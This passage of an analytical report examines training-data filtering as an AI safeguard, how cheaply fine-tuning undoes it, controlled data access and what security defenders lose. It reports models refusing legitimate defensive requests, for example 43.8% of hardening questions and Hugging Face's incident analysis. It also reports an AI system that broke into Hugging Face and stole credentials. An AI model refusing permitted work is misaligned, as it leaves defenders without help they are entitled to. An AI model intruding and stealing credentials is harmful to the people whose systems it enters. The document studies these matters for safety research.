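O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents. They made two passes through the collection, totaling about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps (parameter updates). The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

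Rathi and Radford measured durability differently, by fine-tuning their models on medical papers and counting the tokens each one needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared token removal with the unlearning method that Li and colleagues had tried on Zephyr-7B. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the unlearning took about one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token removal. The unlearned model started out much worse at medical text than any of the filtered models, but it recovered almost as soon as the fine-tuning began.

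Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test on models of up to about one billion parameters and added a safeguard of their own. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, but used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. The table compares the two studies' largest models:

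| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it, relative to unlearning (Rathi and Radford) | Tokens to undo it (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining | 1 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 | not tested |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering plus reversed steps | not tested | 2,090,000 |

The reversed steps made the model about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering alone. They did little damage outside medicine, apart from some to biology. But every safeguard in the study failed within two million tokens, which is only about the length of 20 novels.

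These amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's models withstood, but the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. The other measure, predicting the next word of a medical paper, depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can probably pick up quickly without learning much medicine. A model that has caught up on this measure may therefore still answer medical questions poorly.

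The two medical studies also differ on how much a developer gains by removing tokens instead of whole documents. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token removal took almost nine times as much training to undo as document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's, it took only about twice as much. Differences in model size or filter settings could explain the gap, but developers clearly can't treat the 13-fold figure as a constant.

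It's also unclear whether larger models need more text to recover the removed detail. As Glarou and Jaggi's models grew about ninefold, the document-filtered ones needed slightly less text to catch up (130,000 tokens for the smallest and 100,000 for the largest), while the ones with reversed steps needed about five times more. We can't infer much from either trend about models hundreds of times larger.

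The results for protein models are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single AI chip and cost $47 to $79. Further training on non-viral data alone recovered part of the loss. The cost of restoring performance rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

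The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* correctly says that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned, and calls curation uniquely durable for that reason. But the protein models show that someone can still teach a model the missing capability, and that this sometimes costs less than a textbook.

### Whether good data is the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their own result is enough. They write that 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost.

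The protein study estimates that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs cost about $50 and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. It describes the lost performance as recovered after 10,000 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models were still behind. The $50 therefore paid for only a partial recovery, and nobody has shown what a full one would cost.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is good training material rather than computing. They used a ready-made collection of papers that Li and colleagues had assembled for WMDP. The WMDP datasets and questions together cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone starting from nothing might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than a fairly harmless stand-in. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody understands well how the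 effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

This argument is stronger in some fields than in others. The protein researchers had no such difficulty because the viral sequences they needed were in public databases. Their estimate excluded the cost of finding and preparing data. Many computer security exploits are also already public.

How easily the detail can be restored also depends on how much the editor removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the research so far that filtering out an entire scientific field provides a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic. Defanging removes even less. Nobody has measured how quickly a defanged model would relearn what the editor took out, but it would probably need far less text than a model that had never been trained on the subject, because it lacks only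 the removed details.

Anyone who can supply a missing detail already has it, but adding it to a model lets the model explain it, adapt it and combine it with other material from its training. A single expert could also share the altered model with people who could not have restored the detail themselves. With an open-weight model, the edit may therefore keep the detail from novices only until one capable person publishes a restored version.

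### Editing the documents a model can search

An operator can also put defanged copies in the retrieval corpus, but these only help if the model can't reach the originals some other way.

Suppose a company removes the working exploits from the threat reports in its closed library. A model that can search only this library will find the explanations but not the exploits. If the model can also search the web, it may find the full report on the site of the security firm that wrote it. The defanged copy could make this easier, because it keeps the flaw's name, its official identifier and a clear description, which are good search terms. Removing those too would deprive administrators of the information they need to decide which systems to update.

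In a closed library, the operator can edit each document once, before adding it, and have a person check the difficult ones. The operator doesn't own the pages on the open web, so a program would have to inspect or rewrite every page on its way from the search engine to the model. The user would have to wait for this, and nobody would have checked the result.

A list of permitted sites is simpler, since it makes part of the web like a closed library. It works best when safe and unsafe material are on different sites. In computer security they are often on the same site, because a public code repository can hold a program, its patches and an exploit for it. Blocking the repository would keep both the exploit and the patches from the model.

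None of these limits covers documents that users supply. A provider can run a classifier over pasted text, but that means judging the material again. Users of an open-weight model decide what to connect it to, so the developer can't enforce its choices about search.

### A separate store for vetted users

O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the open-book result for closed models. A provider could train its model on filtered text, keep dual-use documents in a separate database, and give the model access to that database only when it is working for a trusted user. The trusted user would get informed answers without the knowledge being stored in the model's parameters.

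The software that fetches documents has to enforce the restriction, because a model that receives a hazardous document might reveal its contents even when instructed not to. The provider can also see who consulted which documents, withdraw a document, or end a user's access, none of which it can do with knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Ordinary users' sessions could search defanged copies, while vetted users' sessions could search the originals.

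The open-book test suggests that such a store would work for questions that a document answers directly. Harder tasks, such as comparing several methods, need background that a heavily filtered model may not have. Retrieval can restore the detail removed from a defanged model's training text, and that weakness becomes useful here, because a model trained on the explanations would understand what it found in the store.

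Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Since filtering has most of its effect early in training, they expect that a developer could make the second model fairly efficiently by training the filtered one on the excluded material. They expect that an attacker would still find this expensive. A model trained on the material should know the subject better than one that has to look it up, but the provider can't later remove individual documents from the trained model.

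Both arrangements rely on checking users properly, as do the access schemes that already exist for security professionals.

### Biosecurity levels for new data

A protected store achieves little if the same documents are on the web. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the argument for acting early is that nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it is public. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, therefore proposed controlling a small part of such data from the start. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL):

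| Level | Kind of data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
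| BDL-4 | Virus variants more dangerous than known natural ones, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The technical protections accumulate as the levels rise. From BDL-1, the data's keepers would log who uses the data and limit how much anyone can download. From BDL-3, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data instead of taking the data away. The environment's computers accept no incoming internet connections, and staff or software check results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records. For the most hazardous data, the parameters of any model trained in the environment would also have to stay there.

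These controls bear directly on the fourth premise, because restoring an ability takes the same data that the developer left out of training. Some of the group had fine-tuned Evo 2, a DNA model trained on filtered data, on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting human-virus sequences it hadn't seen. They argue that developers could worry less about releasing models openly if such data were harder to get.

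The protein study offers some support. When its filters removed only certain virus families, a mid-sized model got worse mostly on those families, so it evidently needed data about a family to do well on it. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume a model's abilities closely match its training data. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models become good enough at this, the levels would need revising.

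The plan covers only newly created data, so data already in public databases would stay there. It would also need similar rules in every country with major biological laboratories, and expensive secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models. NTI, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, also favours graded access but considers it an open question whether the controls should cover only human pathogens or much more.

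Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent board to decide what belongs at each level, with deadlines for its decisions and a right of appeal. The board would write rules based on virus family, type of measurement and amount of data, so that two laboratories with the same data would assign it the same level. The H5N1 papers divided the NSABB partly because its members had no such rule. Rules like these suit datasets, which come in recognisable types. The levels would be hard to extend to most of the text that language models process, because material such as laboratory advice or a description of a software flaw doesn't fall into such types.

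Restrictions on data can also slow the people who need it most urgently. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, asks how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly is so valuable then. Somebody would still have to recognise the outbreak as significant, and the scientists best placed to do so might be waiting for access to the data.

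## What defenders lose when detail is removed

Restricting hazardous data can slow scientists responding to an outbreak, and keeping hazardous text out of a model's training could slow people responding to a cyberattack. The proposal's fifth premise is that defenders keep what they need. A good description of an attack is enough for some of their work, but other tasks require its actual text or code.

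### Tasks that need the attack itself

Six common tasks have quite different needs:

| Task | Is a description of the attack enough? | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an attack to colleagues | Yes | Nothing |
| Deciding what to fix first | Usually | The affected versions, and news of whether attacks are working |
| Writing a detection rule | Sometimes | Traces of real attacks, and harmless activity to compare them with |
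| Confirming that a patch works | Rarely | An input that triggers the flaw |
| Analysing malware found on a computer | No | The malware |
| Testing a network by attacking it | No | Working exploits |

A model trained on defanged text should be able to explain attacks well and, given current news about attacks, could help an administrator set priorities. But that news depends on people who handle exploits. During the PHP emergency of October 2026, for example, administrators heard that most of the exploit code in circulation failed outside the laboratory, which someone had to find out by examining the code.

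Analysts can still write some detection rules when detail is removed. A description is enough to write a rule that raises an alarm when a web server starts running programs it has never run before, but a rule that looks for a particular piece of attack text can't be written without that text. Both kinds need testing against real activity, because a rule that constantly raises false alarms is useless.

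To confirm that a patch works, a tester runs the same flaw-triggering input on the old version and then on the new one. Checking the version number is easier, but it shows only that somebody installed the update, not that the update fixed the problem.

An example OpenAI published for its GPT-5.5 model shows how much a model can help without writing an exploit. The request concerns a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model declines to write the exploit for an ordinary user, but offers a scanner for affected versions, rules for searching logs, and a document on the flaw's impact and how to fix it. If the user is a verified security professional, it builds a vulnerable demonstration server and writes the code to attack it.

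The answer an ordinary user gets covers the first three tasks in the table but not the fourth. It may also depend on details that the model has learned but leaves out of the answer. A model that has learned what an exploit looks like can write a good detection rule without revealing the exploit, whereas a model trained on defanged text would have to write the rule from the explanation alone.

An analyst who finds malware on a computer can show it to the model, so the model needs to understand unfamiliar malicious code but doesn't need to have memorised it. It might learn this better from real examples than from explanations. That is one reason researchers value collections like SOREL-20M, whose disarmed files are still almost complete.

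### Refusals in a defence competition

Model refusals give some idea of what defenders would lose. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the competition in which students asked models for help. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%.

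The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal if it gave only general guidance and nothing the student could act on. This makes the study more relevant to defanging, because a model without operational detail would give roughly that kind of answer.

The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening, the highest rate for any task. This is surprising because hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, is among the most purely defensive security tasks. The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to incidents. The models refused no requests about analysing logs.

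Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Students were also refused more often when they said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team (21.8%, against 11.6%). People may be more likely to explain themselves when a request is sensitive, which could account for some of the difference. But when the researchers removed the claim from the refused requests, the refusal rate for that group fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have led to some refusals. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers pretending to be researchers.

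The models refused half of the requests that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation. This figure is the most striking but also the most weakly supported, because the paper's percentages imply that only about 120 conversations contained a suspicious word, and only about ten of those also included a claim of authorisation.

Campbell and colleagues then trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program that used the overall meaning of the request scored 0.83, while one that used only suspicious words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. The models apparently refused requests because they broadly resembled harmful ones. A classifier that filters training text could easily make the same mistake, because defenders and attackers write about the same things.

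All three models date from 2024, and newer ones refuse less readily. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the model itself declined only 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But those tests covered 16 policy areas, not just security, and excluded the separate classifiers that now do much of the blocking.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and stole credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records, which contained real attack commands and payloads, to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

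The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them finish a job in hours that they said would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

Fortune (2026) later reported that Hugging Face said it had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. (This must have been an earlier Opus than Opus 5, which came out on 24 July.) Fortune also reported that OpenAI said the attack had come from a combination of its own models, including one it had not yet released.

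Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious payloads during an attack. He said open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, went further and argued that American companies shouldn't restrict tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty.

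Hugging Face is more cautious in its own account. It says the experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face's staff were analysing logs, the one task for which Campbell and colleagues found no refusals. The results probably differed because a log of a successful attack contains the attack itself, whereas a log of ordinary network traffic looks harmless. A provider therefore needs more than a list of acceptable tasks to decide what to allow. An editor deciding what to keep also needs to do more than identify defensive documents, since the most useful ones may quote the most attack text.

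The case is less informative about whether a model trained on defanged text could have done the work. The payloads were in the records, so the model only had to interpret them. It might have learned enough from explanations of similar attacks, but nothing suggests that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on defanged text.

### How Anthropic's classifiers sort requests

Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. For these safeguards, Anthropic divides security work into four categories. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and exploit development, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. "Low-risk dual use" includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large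 share as a safety margin, because a classifier that let them all through would also let through more dangerous ones.

The last category is benign use, which includes fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any of this, so refusing Hugging Face's requests was a mistake by the company's own standard.

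The safeguards use a small program called a probe to read the model's internal activity during every conversation. When the probe finds something suspicious, a second language model decides whether to block the conversation. Running this larger model only on suspicious conversations saves computation, much as the two-stage filter of O'Brien and colleagues did for training text.

Opus 5 has the same safeguards, except that any user may ask it to look for flaws in source code, the form programmers write. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form computers run, because it considers these searches more common among attackers. The distinction makes sense for a company's private code, which outsiders normally can't read, but less sense for open-source software, whose code attackers can read as easily as anyone. It also hinders malware analysts, who usually have only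 the compiled program and whose requests may look much like an attacker's.

Anthropic still doesn't let ordinary users write exploits with its models. People can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, so Anthropic tries to stop its models from automating that step.

The change to source code was meant to reduce unnecessary blocks as well. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The system card for Opus 5 gives figures from one evaluation, FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that emphasises science and engineering:

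| | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model that classifiers flagged | 42% | 5% |
| Attempts with at least one flagged call | 26% | 4% |
| Average score | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The 42% figure shows how much harmless work a wide safety margin can flag, but it doesn't measure the share of legitimate security work that Fable 5 blocks. Few of the tasks seem to have involved security, and biology classifiers may have caused some of the flags, since some tasks involved computational biology. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no safety classifiers on the same tasks.

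Flagged calls in this evaluation went to the older Opus 4.8 instead of failing, which probably lowered Fable 5's score. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests, and the same fallback explains why. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside testing, Fable 5 also fell back to the older model on every task in ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. These tasks aren't attacks, but they start from a compiled program, as much malicious work does.

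Anthropic also had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions from real traffic about security. Opus 5's classifiers blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, yet caught nearly as many harmful requests. If the grading is right, much of what Fable 5's classifiers blocked was harmless work that Anthropic could allow without letting through many more harmful requests. Anthropic made that correction within weeks by adjusting classifiers outside the model. A developer who discovered a similar mistake in a training filter would have to retrain the model or teach it the missing material afterwards.

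### Access for verified defenders

A company can also lift its blocks for particular people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
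| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Individuals show government ID and may have to take a live photo of themselves. An organisation that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as testers' professional certificates, and must meet security requirements like background checks. The organisation can give access to at most 75 people. The US government helps review applications for the highest level. Anthropic normally logs participants' activity to detect misuse.

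The first level covers most of what Hugging Face needed. But a two-day target is too slow for a company already under attack, so defenders have to apply in advance. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing work their level allows.

Some defenders won't qualify for access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are reasonable, but hospitals and power companies also need protection in countries where Anthropic may be reluctant to grant access.

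OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added more levels of access, the highest of which included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which at the time gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

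The two companies' access policies have since become more similar. Anthropic has opened its Mythos models to verified individuals, while OpenAI is being more careful with its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it when it came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find flaws and confirm that attackers could exploit them, while staying within limits set by the user.

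OpenAI and Anthropic both want defenders to have these abilities before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* gives the same reason for the limited release of Mythos Preview. NATO has made heavy use of its access, processing up to 300 billion tokens a month under a programme that includes confirming flaws and testing fixes, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Both tasks are among those where a description is least likely to be enough.

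### What verification can't restore

Verified access works because the model already has the knowledge, so the provider only has to check who is asking and switch off a block. If a developer has removed the knowledge from the training text, the provider must supply the missing text through a search tool, train the model further, or offer a different model. In the botulinum case, federal scientists similarly had a good reason to test antitoxins but couldn't start without the bacterium.

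Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic tried to reduce the model's attack skills during training and also blocked dangerous requests. Verifying a user could lift the blocks but could not restore any skill that training had removed. Similarly, a verified user of Opus 5 gets a model that finds flaws well but is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic can fill this gap by also giving verified users a Mythos model, but it then has to build and maintain a model that has the knowledge.

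A model can't reveal something it doesn't know, even if a user gets past its refusals. This matters most for open-weight models, because their users can remove refusals. But defenders also turn to open-weight models when a commercial provider blocks them, so defenders could lose the most from defanging in the models where the case for it is strongest. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 without realistic attack text, the model might have been less useful to attackers, but it might also have been unable to help Hugging Face.

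How much defenders would lose depends on how much real attack text adds to a model's defensive skill. The companies' security models don't isolate this effect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive work, made it less likely to refuse, and added the ability to analyse compiled programs. A user who finds it more helpful than the standard model can't tell how much of the improvement comes from new knowledge and how much from fewer refusals.

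Researchers could train two models, one with real attack text and one without, and compare both their usefulness to defenders and their ability to write exploits. To test the defensive side, they would switch off refusals and ask both models to explain new attacks, write detection rules and analyse malware samples. They would count the attacks each rule caught and the false alarms it raised. If the model trained without attack text did nearly as well on these defensive tasks, the fifth premise would look much stronger.

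### The dispute over publishing exploits

Security researchers argued about how much attack detail to release long before language models existed. Supporters of publishing exploits point out that testers need them to check systems and fixes. A public demonstration also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a flaw as theoretical, and the most capable attackers can write their own exploits anyway. Opponents reply that many organisations install updates slowly, and that a ready-made exploit lets people with little skill attack them in the meantime.

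Reporting the flaws themselves is less disputed. Anthropic notes that the security community has long believed responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and that the US government agrees. But defenders learn what to fix from a report of a flaw, whereas an exploit is mostly useful for testing whether they have fixed it. Anthropic accepts the case for disclosure and still blocks exploit writing for ordinary users, so it evidently doesn't think the case for disclosure extends to exploits.

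The PHP flaws provide some evidence of who benefits first from published exploits. The first attackers started before the flaws were public, so published exploits came too late to help them. Most of the people who later copied the code gained little because it was unreliable. If it had worked, it could have done much more harm, since millions of PHP services were still vulnerable while it circulated.

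An editor of training text faces a milder version of this problem, because there is a delay between collecting the text and releasing the model. Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with knowledge up to May. Any exploit in its training text was at least about two months old by then, and many organisations would have had time to install the fix. An editor could lengthen the delay by keeping old exploits and leaving out recent ones. Defenders could still learn from realistic examples through the model, and slow organisations would have more time to install fixes. But the model could still learn general techniques from the old exploits and apply them to new flaws.

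A fixed waiting period would also treat every exploit alike. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request by how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to need it. An editor could assess exploits in a similar way and keep, for instance, a simple example that security courses use every year. The hardest part would be estimating what defenders will need, because they often find out only when an attack has begun.
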